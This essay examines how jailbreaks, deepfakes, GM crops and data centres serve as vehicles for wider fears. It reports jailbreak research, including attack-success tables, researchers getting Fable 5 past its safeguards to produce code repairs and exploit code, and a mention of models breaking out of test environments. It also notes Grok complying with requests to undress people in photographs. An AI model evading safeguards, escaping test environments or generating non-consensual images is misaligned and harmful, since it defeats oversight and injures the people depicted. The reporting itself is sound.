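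Anthropic published a draft scale in summer 2026 that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, whatever the other three factors are. For example, a jailbreak would have scored highly if it had led a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021, before any other tool could. A jailbreak that produces the same output today scores zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

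A company that sells models has an interest in a scale that gives most jailbreaks a low score. But the reasoning behind such a scale can also produce a high score. In a post on biology, Anthropic says that its model Fable 5 could provide capabilities unavailable elsewhere to someone developing a biological weapon. A rare jailbreak that elicits such help could matter more than a common one that elicits information already in textbooks.

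### Sydney and the hidden self

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing a jailbreak they called DAN, short for "do anything now". Reporters described DAN as the chatbot's alter ego. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked for about two hours with a new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. It told him its name was Sydney, it loved him and it wanted to be alive. The newspaper put "I Want to Be Alive" in the transcript's headline.

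The evidence was one long conversation in which Roose asked the chatbot about its darker side, and nobody had measured anything. The conversation was a jailbreak only in the loose sense that Microsoft had not wanted the chatbot to give the answers it gave. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and limited them to five exchanges.

A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can write in many voices, and the one that appears when a user looks for something sinister is no more its real self than the polite one. But the headline suited a fear of losing control, in which a jailbreak reveals what the polite assistant really is. The episode did show that Microsoft had released a product without knowing what it would write, which is a narrower, justified worry.

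Some people who study AI risk take jailbreaks as evidence that models have learned aims their developers did not intend. The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* makes this argument. It has some force, because a model that firmly aimed to avoid harm should not abandon that aim when somebody words a request cleverly. But the model could also have misunderstood the request, much as a con artist can fool an honest bank clerk. One participant in the discussion cited a paper as "solid mathematical proof" that developers can never fix jailbreaks, then reread it and withdrew the strongest part of the claim.

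### DeepSeek and the rival country

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones at an apparently much lower cost, and American technology shares fell sharply. On 31 January researchers from the American company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had blocked none of the 50 harmful requests they attacked it with. Wired's headline was "DeepSeek's Safety Guardrails Failed Every Test Researchers Threw at Its AI Chatbot".

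The headline was accurate, but Cisco had also published results for five American models.

| Model | Developer | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% |

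R1 did worse than Meta's model on two requests out of 50, a gap that chance could easily explain. The table shows large differences between models, but these don't line up neatly with country. Both R1 and Llama were free to download, so anyone with some technical skill could have retrained them to stop refusing requests.

Later evidence against DeepSeek was stronger. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The technical claim that DeepSeek was vulnerable to jailbreaks was largely right. But a refusal test doesn't show whether the Chinese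 government can read users' data or influence a model's answers, two of the main worries Americans might have about relying on foreign AI.

### Fable 5 and the untrustworthy company

Nine months later Lutnick acted against an American company over a jailbreak. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking work, and Mythos 5, for a few trusted organisations, with fewer safeguards. A hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Researchers at Amazon then reported another way past the safeguards. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) cites a source who said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among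 the technology leaders who raised concerns.

On 12 June, Lutnick barred foreigners from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. An official told Axios that the government had acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the research, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Anthropic's models software with publicly known flaws and some new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first but later repaired the code, and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this everyday work for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to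 exploit a flaw, but says that all eight other models the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could do the same.

Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose, gave Moussouris the research. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, but by her account her colleagues had not read the research. Still, anyone with the report can easily check their claim that other models could do the same work.

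The jailbreak came to stand for two wider fears, that foreign adversaries could get past the safeguards and that Anthropic could not be trusted. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes officials reasoning that if Americans could do it, so could adversaries. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint that Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Officials had also asked the company to delay the release, without success. They may have had good reason to be annoyed, but a model's ability to repair faulty code is poor evidence about whether the company is honest.

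Opponents of strict safeguards also appealed to fear of China. In another post, Moussouris argued that models which refuse to help defenders are "handing China extra penalty shots".

Senator Mark Warner asked whether the government's motive was national security "or something else". CyberScoop notes that the order did not cover a similar OpenAI product, which suggests that officials cared about more than what the model could do. But they had received a report about Anthropic's model, and they lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard against the reported technique. If hostility to the company had been their only reason, the safeguard should have made little difference. However, an official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, so the safeguard may not have been why they lifted the controls.

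*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that the new safeguard blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, not jailbreaks in general. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time, although Anthropic says that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure could falsely reassure a reader, just as the word "jailbreak" could have falsely alarmed her three weeks earlier.

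Many people who find jailbreaks alarming may be worried about jailbreaks themselves, rather than about some wider loss of control. CyberScoop cites a survey of 18,000 people worldwide in which the four most common concerns about AI were misinformation, deepfakes, help for hackers and help for terrorists building weapons, all of which safeguards are supposed to prevent.

### A useful measure or a distraction?

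Jailbreaks are convenient subjects for research papers because they are quick to demonstrate and easy to count. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, published on the ICLR machine-learning conference's blog site, Rando complained in 2025 that the field was turning into another ImageNet, a contest to label photographs with the fewest errors. He advises researchers not to work on new jailbreaks without a very good reason. He also reports the reply that people are poor judges of their own work's importance, so the reviewers who decide what gets published should share the responsibility.

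Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why many papers may add up to little progress. Earlier researchers who tried to fool image-labeling programs agreed on rules, such as changing each pixel only slightly, and still haven't solved the problem after a decade. Jailbreak researchers have no comparable rules, because an attack can be any text and nobody has formally defined a harmful answer. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so one team often can't repeat another's test. Rando and colleagues recommend smaller, precisely defined problems for research aimed at scientific understanding, but they still see value in demonstrating an attack when the potential harm is clear and immediate.

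Another complaint is that refusals are the wrong thing to study. A jailbreak test measures whether a model resists a user who wants to misuse it, but reveals little about what the model will do when nobody is trying to trick it. A model could refuse every forbidden request and still break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in summer 2026. Counting jailbreak papers would not show how much this matters, because the count would not show what the researchers would have studied instead.

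Defenders of the research can point to shared tests, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, that let teams compare results more fairly, and to better safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse had risen from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That is a large improvement, and hours of expert work are easier to interpret than a percentage. The result also fits Rando and colleagues' warning that developers have made ordinary attacks harder while barely improving protection against the best ones.

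The Fable 5 episode gives some support to each side. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that outside and internal testers then spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. After the government imposed export controls over the Amazon report, Anthropic worked with officials and trained another safeguard within three weeks, but this safeguard also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Moussouris had warned that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs. If she is right, the new safeguard may have reassured officials without fixing a real fault.

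*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests judging an attack by how much safer a model becomes when its developers use the attack to improve it. In its experiments, the safety gain was only weakly related to how often the attack had worked on an undefended model. Researchers who compete for the highest success rate may therefore overlook the attacks that would most help developers improve safety.

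## Deepfakes: fake video and the fear that nothing can be trusted

People drew broad conclusions from narrow tests of jailbreaks. The word "deepfake" first referred to a specific kind of sexual abuse, and people later used it for a much wider fear that nobody will be able to trust a recording again.

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who started a forum in November 2017 for people who used AI to put famous women's faces into pornographic videos. Reddit closed the forum three months later, but the software was already spreading.

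### What the first count found

Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) tried to count the deepfake videos on the open web in *The State of Deepfakes*. They did this for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold tools for detecting deepfakes. They found 14,678 videos, almost twice as many as seven months earlier, and 96% were pornographic. On the five pornographic sites they studied most closely, every person whose face had been used was a woman, and a quarter of these women were South Korean pop singers. The videos on four of these sites had more than 134 million views.

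The researchers found specialist sites by searching Google for phrases such as "deepfake porn website" and following links from forums. These sites held 13,254 videos, and mainstream pornographic sites held another 802. On YouTube the researchers counted only channels devoted to deepfakes, because an ordinary search mostly returned videos *about* deepfakes.

This method finds videos whose makers advertise them as fake. A propagandist would not advertise a video that way, and a man tormenting a former girlfriend might send one only to her friends. The 96% figure therefore describes openly traded deepfakes well, but not all deepfakes. The method may also have made the victims look more famous than they were, because the researchers identified people by looking up names in a database of well-known people. They found that 99% of those in the pornographic videos were entertainers.

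An app called DeepNude showed how easily the abuse could reach other women. Launched in June 2019, it turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about 30 seconds. It did not work on men, because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. A critical article brought so many visitors that the website crashed within a day, and the makers withdrew the app. Copies soon circulated anyway, and one new service charged $1 per photograph. The paid version of the original app had stamped every picture as fake, but the harm does not depend on fooling anyone. The legal scholar Danielle Citron told Deeptrace that sexual deepfakes tell people "that their bodies are not their own".

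### How the fear widened

Ajder and colleagues' report is about a trade in sexual abuse, but its foreword makes a claim about all recorded evidence. Giorgio Patrini, Deeptrace's chief executive, wrote there that the belief in video and audio as reliable records of reality was "no longer tenable". His company had a commercial reason to take that view, since far more customers need to authenticate recordings than need to detect pornography. But his colleague Henry Ajder was already uneasy about the discussion, and Tech Times (2019) quotes him as saying that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" while people forgot a current problem that was harming many women.

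In a 2019 article in the California Law Review, Citron and Robert Chesney described deepfakes as a threat to individuals, including through sexual exploitation, and to democracy and national security. They also warned that once the public knows a video can be fake, someone caught on a genuine recording can deny it more convincingly. They called this benefit the *liar's dividend*.

By then the word "deepfake" covered at least four claims. The first was that a fake sexual video harms the woman it shows, which the victims could confirm. The second was that a fake can mislead some voters, which an experiment can test. The third was that fakes will change the result of an election, which is much harder to establish because many other things also affect the result. The fourth was that people will stop believing recordings altogether. The fourth claim is closer to a diffuse anxiety than to a technical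 risk claim because it doesn't specify any event that would show it to be false.

Forecasters often moved between these claims. Paul Scharre, a security analyst, told Deeptrace in 2019 that it was "only a matter of time" before somebody used deepfakes to try to manipulate an election. He was right, but predicting that somebody will try is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will work. Others warned of a wave of political deepfakes before the 2020 US election, but it did not arrive. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation first among short-term global risks, and said that AI was amplifying them. That category includes every kind of falsehood, so someone could rank it first without thinking that deepfakes were the main problem.

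### The elections of 2024

Shortly afterwards, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in a copy of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact reports that a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and that the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. According to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy*, state election officials later testified that the call had no discernible effect on turnout, which was the highest in years. Turnout might have been even higher without the call, but a large effect seems unlikely.

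In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases that Wired magazine had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether each was meant to deceive and estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis had openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams that used politicians' faces. In each deceptive case, hiring a video editor or voice actor to make similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

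Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the supply of fakes matters less than the demand for them. People readily accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe, and extra falsehoods compete for the same audience. Simple editing therefore often works as well as AI. In 2019 somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. The edited video had more than six million views on Twitter within about two months. In the 2024 US campaign, the News Literacy Project recorded seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-generated fakes.

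The cost estimates are less reassuring than they look. Using AI to make one fake saves perhaps $300, which hardly matters to a political campaign. But 1,000 different fakes would cost $300,000 without AI and only $1,000 at the magician's price. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that people still have to see the fakes, and AI doesn't make distribution cheaper. This is a good answer for politics but a poor one for sexual deepfakes, because an abuser doesn't need a large or receptive audience, and one who might never have hired an editor can afford an app.

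Other counts from 2024 also found few influential fakes. Vice describes a study by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, that identified just 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that year's European elections, mostly among people who already agreed with them. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as observing that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the US campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to hurricanes.

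All these counts depend on somebody noticing a fake and reporting it. They miss most of what people send in private messages and any fake good enough to escape detection. Wired's list was also incomplete, since a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, although it began in September 2023. And no list of incidents can show whether people gradually come to trust recordings less. The evidence from 2024 therefore counts heavily against the prediction that deepfakes would soon decide elections, but is of little use for judging the slower loss of trust that Patrini had in mind.

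### The midterms of November 2026

Campaigns may also have held back from using generative AI in 2024. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of it because they expected the press and the public to object. That reluctance weakened in 2026. One policy analyst attributes this partly to the Trump administration's use of AI images in its own announcements.

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads by May 2026, backed by about $20 million. By early September it had found 164, backed by just under $80 million, and 69% of them did not disclose their use of AI (Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026)). The researchers looked for disclosures, press reports and visual signs of AI, so they certainly missed some. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters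 ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports the project's October figures as 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the final total at $187 million and attributed 90% of the ads to groups affiliated with the Republicans.

Much of this money paid for images that were obviously fake. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles who appeared as Batman and a candidate for governor of California who appeared as a gladiator. Xinhua describes one of the nastier advertisements, which showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

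The advertisements seem to have changed few votes. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his Senate race in Texas, and that Republicans lost heavily elsewhere. Talarico's victory doesn't show that the deepfakes had no effect, because he might have won by more without them. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the advertisements. Still, Republicans used AI far more and did badly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fake video can win an election.

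Experiments suggest the same. PoliSciData summarises two randomised studies that used professionally made deepfakes of politicians. Many viewers believed the videos, but the videos were no more persuasive than other forms of misinformation.

The most troubling finding from 2026 was that most of the popular chatbots tested, which people might use to check a video, could not recognise AI-generated images, sound or video, even when they had made it themselves. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the tests, which were run by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York. The chatbots did consistently reject conspiracy theories about elections. Ahmed also describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write articles by seven imaginary reporters and placed almost 100 invented news stories in small and medium-sized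 outlets around the world. The operation therefore relied on readers' trust in a news site rather than in video.

### When the recording is real

Ajder and colleagues' report describes two cases in which claims that a video was a deepfake featured in political trouble. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of sight for months. To end the rumours, his government released a video of his New Year's address, but he looked so odd that many people, including a Gabonese politician, declared it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as evidence that something was wrong with him. A forensic analysis later found no sign of manipulation. In Malaysia a government minister and his supporters dismissed a sex video as a deepfake made to destroy his career. International experts found no sign of manipulation, but that finding could not establish who was in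 the video.

People in Gabon already suspected the government of hiding the president's illness or death, and the technical claim that the video was a deepfake stood in for that suspicion. The claim appears to have been false, but the suspicion was partly right, because the government said that Bongo had suffered a severe stroke. Showing that the video was genuine would not have told people whether he could govern.

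The Malaysian case is closer to what Chesney and Citron predicted, a public figure who may gain by calling a recording fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether this tactic works through five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals involving politicians. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In the other, the politician accused opponents of a smear to rally supporters. The researchers then compared support for the politician among these participants with support among those who had read a different response or none.

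The study had 11,820 participants read about the scandal and 3,467 watch a video of it. False denials raised support for the politician among readers, whichever party they favoured. Schiff and colleagues found that these denials helped the politician more than an apology or silence did. The denials largely failed among participants who saw the video. In a further experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

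Denial worked best against written reports, which politicians could call lies long before deepfakes existed, and least well against video. This is almost the reverse of what people who fear deepfakes would expect, since deepfakes were supposed to discredit video.

The video result is less certain than the text result because far fewer people saw the videos. If the researchers divided both samples into groups in the same proportions, an effect among the video viewers would have to be nearly twice as large (√(11,820/3,467) ≈ 1.85) to stand out from chance. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) call the video results inconclusive. They note that the appeal to uncertainty worked no better than giving no response, but that there were some signs that the accusation of a smear worked. They also question the assumption that people readily believe what they see. Schiff and colleagues limited their conclusion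 about video to the time of writing, May 2024, before voters had seen $187 million worth of AI advertising.

Real footage can also look fake even when nobody claims it is. In 2024 a clip of the British MP Rachael Maskell speaking in favour of migration spread among right-wing accounts. Verdict reports that her words and mouth did not seem to match and that the BBC logo appeared to move, both of which suggested AI. The clip was genuine but misleading because it dated from 2015, which a viewer checking only for AI would have missed.

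### Can a warning do harm?

Warnings about deepfakes may add to the problem if they make people doubt genuine recordings. They help if people become better at telling real videos from fake ones, rather than simply believing less of everything.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two in every 100 political videos a woman sees are fake, and that a warning makes her ten percentage points less likely to believe any video, real or fake. Over 100 videos, the warning prevents an average of 0.2 false beliefs (2 × 0.1) but leads her to reject 9.8 genuine videos (98 × 0.1). The harm far outweighs the benefit because fakes are rare. If half the videos were fake, the two effects would balance. A warning that makes sense on a site full of fakes could therefore do harm on the evening news.

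In two survey experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them pick out the fakes, but did make them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos. In an earlier British experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. The videos left viewers uncertain more often than they misled them, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less.

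Other results are less alarming. In the studies PoliSciData summarises, short warnings only sometimes reduced belief in deepfakes, and the effect was modest. People with better political and technical knowledge were consistently better at telling real videos from fake ones. Partisan bias affected people's judgements of genuine videos more than their judgements of fakes, so people may mainly doubt recordings that embarrass their own side rather than lose trust in all recordings. Schiff and colleagues found that false claims of misinformation did not lower general trust in the media, though a single statement in a survey has much less influence than years of headlines.

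The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. Short experiments can't settle whether it has. The alarm was certainly widespread. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. That expectation was reasonable, and it is different from believing that no video can be trusted. By September, Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) was reporting experts' fear that voters would start to doubt real material as well as fall for fakes.

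Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the alarm keeps returning after each failed forecast because blaming AI is oddly comforting. It turns a broad worry about public information, they argue, into a separate problem with its own solution. The causes they consider more important, such as political polarisation and the collapse of newspapers' income, have no technical fix. They trace similar worries back to photo retouching, which led to a bill in the US Congress in 1912. If they are right, some people use the fear of deepfakes to express a distrust of politicians and the press that a perfect detector would not remove. Researchers could test this interpretation by telling people that such a detector exists and seeing whether they trust the news any more.

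### A label or a removal

American lawmakers acted early against both pornographic and political deepfakes. Tech Brew (2019) reports that California passed two laws in the same week. One let people sue anyone who made a pornographic deepfake of them without their consent, and the other banned deepfakes that targeted a political candidate within 60 days of an election. Virginia had already extended its ban on non-consensual pornography to cover deepfakes.

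By June 2026 more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that applied to political advertising, but there was no such federal law, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The most common type of state law requires a disclaimer. The American Prospect (2026) complains that most of these laws therefore don't limit the use of deepfakes at all. But a disclaimer addresses deception, which is the harm election laws are meant to prevent, and a wider ban could also prohibit satire such as the Batman video in Los Angeles, which misled nobody.

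A disclaimer does almost nothing for someone in a sexual deepfake, as the stamp on DeepNude's pictures had shown. The remedy has to be removal or punishment, and Congress provided for both in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. It also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Free-speech groups objected that platforms would delete lawful material because they would have too little time to check each complaint.

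Around the start of 2026, while platforms were still preparing for that deadline, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and the company restricted what Grok could do with pictures of real people. Governments reacted within days to a specific harm with identifiable victims. No political deepfake had produced a comparable response, although political deepfakes had been a prominent fear for much longer.

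Congress thus legislated first against the abuse that gave deepfakes their name, but it did so more than seven years after the Reddit forum opened. Attention to elections may have contributed to the delay. It may also have helped, because politicians who feared deepfakes of themselves had a reason to learn about the technology, and California passed its two laws together.

### Whom do the detectors protect?

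Ajder and colleagues observed in 2019 that much of the media attention to deepfakes concerned elections and cyberattacks. If research funding followed that coverage, detection projects were designed around politicians, although most known victims were women. But media coverage is poor evidence of how research money was spent. To show that it was misdirected, somebody would have to sort grants and papers by the kind of deepfake they addressed, and many would fit no single category.

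The usual defence is that the same tools serve both purposes. A program that finds traces of face-swapping works the same way whether the face belongs to a senator or a schoolgirl. Provenance tools, which attach a signed record of a file's origin and later changes, are equally general. Both could help a woman prove to an employer or the police that a picture of her is fake. Detection could also help a platform find copies of a video it has agreed to remove.

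This defence is sound but limited, because the two problems raise different questions. The central question about a political video is usually whether it is real, while for a sexual one it is whether the person shown consented, which a detector can't determine. Visitors to the sites Deeptrace counted already knew the videos were fake. The victims needed a quick way to get the videos removed, apps that would not make them, and police who took complaints seriously. Better detection would not have prevented the abuse on X either, since the company already knew its own chatbot had made the pictures.

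## Data centres: objections fitted to the rules of the forum

A tool that can only check whether a video is real does little for a woman who never agreed to appear in it. People who object to a new crop or building can face a similar mismatch, because the body that decides the matter can consider only some objections. They may then lead with an objection it accepts, even though they know they have others. In this way, a safety claim can stand in for other concerns without anyone being confused about the risk.

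### Crops that only a hazard could stop

The European dispute over genetically modified crops shows how this works. The approval system Europe set up in the early 1990s assessed whether each new crop variety would harm human health or the environment. According to Van Zwanenberg's *The unravelling of technocratic orthodoxy?*, it did not consider whether anyone needed the crop, and it compared any damage with the damage intensive farming already did. People who objected to intensive farming therefore started at a disadvantage, because the system judged new crops against the kind of farming they opposed.

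In one early case, British regulators accepted an oilseed rape that could survive a weedkiller, but Denmark and Austria objected that farmers might spray more and that the crop might breed with wild plants to produce weeds the chemical could not kill. The British had already considered both possibilities and set them aside, reasoning that extra spraying would result from how farmers managed the crop and that resistant weeds would be an "agricultural problem" rather than environmental harm. Denmark relied on groundwater for drinking and was trying to keep farm chemicals out of it, so its objection was about a real hazard as well as a style of farming. The European Commission overruled such objections and approved the new varieties.

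Italy's parliament worried about dependence on multinational companies and the loss of traditional crops, but regulators had no power to consider either concern. A government that wanted to ban an approved crop had to use a "safeguard clause", which allowed a national ban only if new scientific information showed a risk to health or the environment. In the years after 2000, Germany, France, Austria and Italy all banned crops under this clause. The European Food Safety Authority found that none of the bans had enough scientific support, and the Commission ruled them illegal, but none of the four governments backed down.

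Their persistence suggests that the stated hazard was not their only reason. Torgersen suspected political motives when some governments cited unresolved risks to oppose an insect-resistant maize. He pointed out that only arguments with scientific backing can survive a court challenge. But van Zwanenberg attributes the bans to disagreements about which effects count as harm and how much evidence is enough. A government can sincerely disagree with a food safety agency on both points.

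Some of the scientific evidence was also open to dispute. Measurements of how much pollen reached a point 100 metres from modified oilseed rape differed by a factor of a billion. A laboratory study found that more lacewing larvae died when they ate caterpillars raised on insect-resistant maize. British advisers replied that the larvae would have a more varied diet in a real field. Critics thought this reasonable, but noted that advisers rarely raised the same doubt about laboratory studies that found no harm. Anyone who suspected the advisers of favouring the industry could therefore say so in entirely technical language.

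### What the trade panel decided

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and in 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Amicus Curiae Brief* (Busch, Grove-White and colleagues, 2004), which five scholars including Brian Wynne submitted to the WTO panel, explains why the case depended on science. Only the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires countries to base their rules on scientific evidence even when those rules treat foreign and domestic goods alike. A government whose citizens disliked corporate farming therefore had to defend its policy as an assessment of risk.

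Busch and colleagues asked the panel to recognise that every risk assessment includes judgements about what is worth protecting. They argued that these judgements matter most when knowledge is uncertain and people disagree, as with genetically modified crops. On that view, Europe could reasonably take time to gather evidence and consult the public.

The panel reported on 29 September 2006. According to the US Trade Representative's official summary, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel found that Europe had applied a general moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, although European representatives had told the panel that none existed. It found that the moratorium had caused "undue delays" and that approvals had been unduly slow for 24 of the 27 products in the complaint. The panel also ruled against all the national bans before it, because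 none was based on the kind of risk assessment the agreement required.

The ruling was narrow. The American Society of International Law's commentary, *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* (2006), notes that the panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe or whether Europe's approval procedure was lawful in general. It treated the moratorium as a failure of procedure, so it never had to decide whether the moratorium needed a scientific justification. After three years and a report of about 1,000 pages, governments had a ruling that Europe had been too slow, but none on whether a country could refuse a crop because its people didn't want the kind of farming that came with it.

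### What people asked in discussion groups

*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2002) provides the fullest evidence of what Europeans wanted to know about genetically modified crops. It draws on 55 focus groups held in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 1998 and 2000. Participants asked why anyone needed the crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies. They also asked who would be responsible if something went wrong. Of the 12 main questions the report lists, only about three concern how well anyone had assessed the risks and uncertainties.

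Marris and colleagues reject the idea that safety was a pretext. Their list of ten "myths" about the public includes the belief that opposition comes from "other" ethical or political factors. Participants' distrust of institutions was part of their argument about safety, because they judged the danger partly by how institutions had behaved before, especially over BSE, or mad cow disease.

The same groups were more favourable to medicines made with genetic engineering. In *Public perceptions of transgenic products*, Marris (2001) reports that participants thought patients could read about side effects, ask a doctor and refuse the treatment. They also knew that regulators tested drugs in stages and withdrew harmful ones. They saw none of these protections for food. The benefits to sick people also mattered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of institutions, but it shows that participants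 weren't reacting only to the technique.

Focus groups can't show how many people hold a view. But much the same arguments came up in all five countries, including those with little public debate at the time, so it's unlikely that campaigners or newspapers had simply supplied them. Some participants also wanted a way around the approval system. They wanted modified food to be labelled so that shoppers could boycott it and tell manufacturers about concerns other than health.

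European officials organised public discussions of farm biotechnology. Levidow (2022) argues that these discussions assumed the technology was progress and ended up "channelling deeper conflicts into regulatory issues". If he is right, inviting the public to speak made little difference while the organisers still decided what the discussion was about.

### What a planning board can consider

Most American disputes over data centres begin with a local council or planning board. The law varies by state, but much depends on whether the developer needs the land rezoned. If so, elected councillors usually have wide discretion and can refuse because they would rather keep the land as farmland. If the zoning already allows a data centre under certain conditions, a board has to apply the criteria in the local ordinance, which typically cover noise, traffic, building height, distance from homes, drainage,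 and water and sewer capacity. The board must base its decision on evidence, and a court can overturn a refusal that rests on general dislike of the project.

A zoning ordinance has no criterion for whether AI will replace office workers or whether the company behind the project has too much power. Electricity prices are usually a matter for a state utility commission. If a resident has a few minutes to speak about a project that she thinks will drain the aquifer and help put her children out of work, a lawyer would therefore advise her to talk about the aquifer and to bring a hydrologist.

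Rules can also lead people to hide a health fear. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, American local governments cannot refuse a mobile phone mast because of its radio emissions if these meet federal limits. A resident who fears the radiation has a reason to complain about the view instead, in which case a claim about appearance stands in for a claim about technical risk.

Even a refusal may not last. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, report that the developers sued and a settlement let construction go ahead. A small town that expects to be sued has another reason to limit its objections to what it can prove.

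### How much opposition there is

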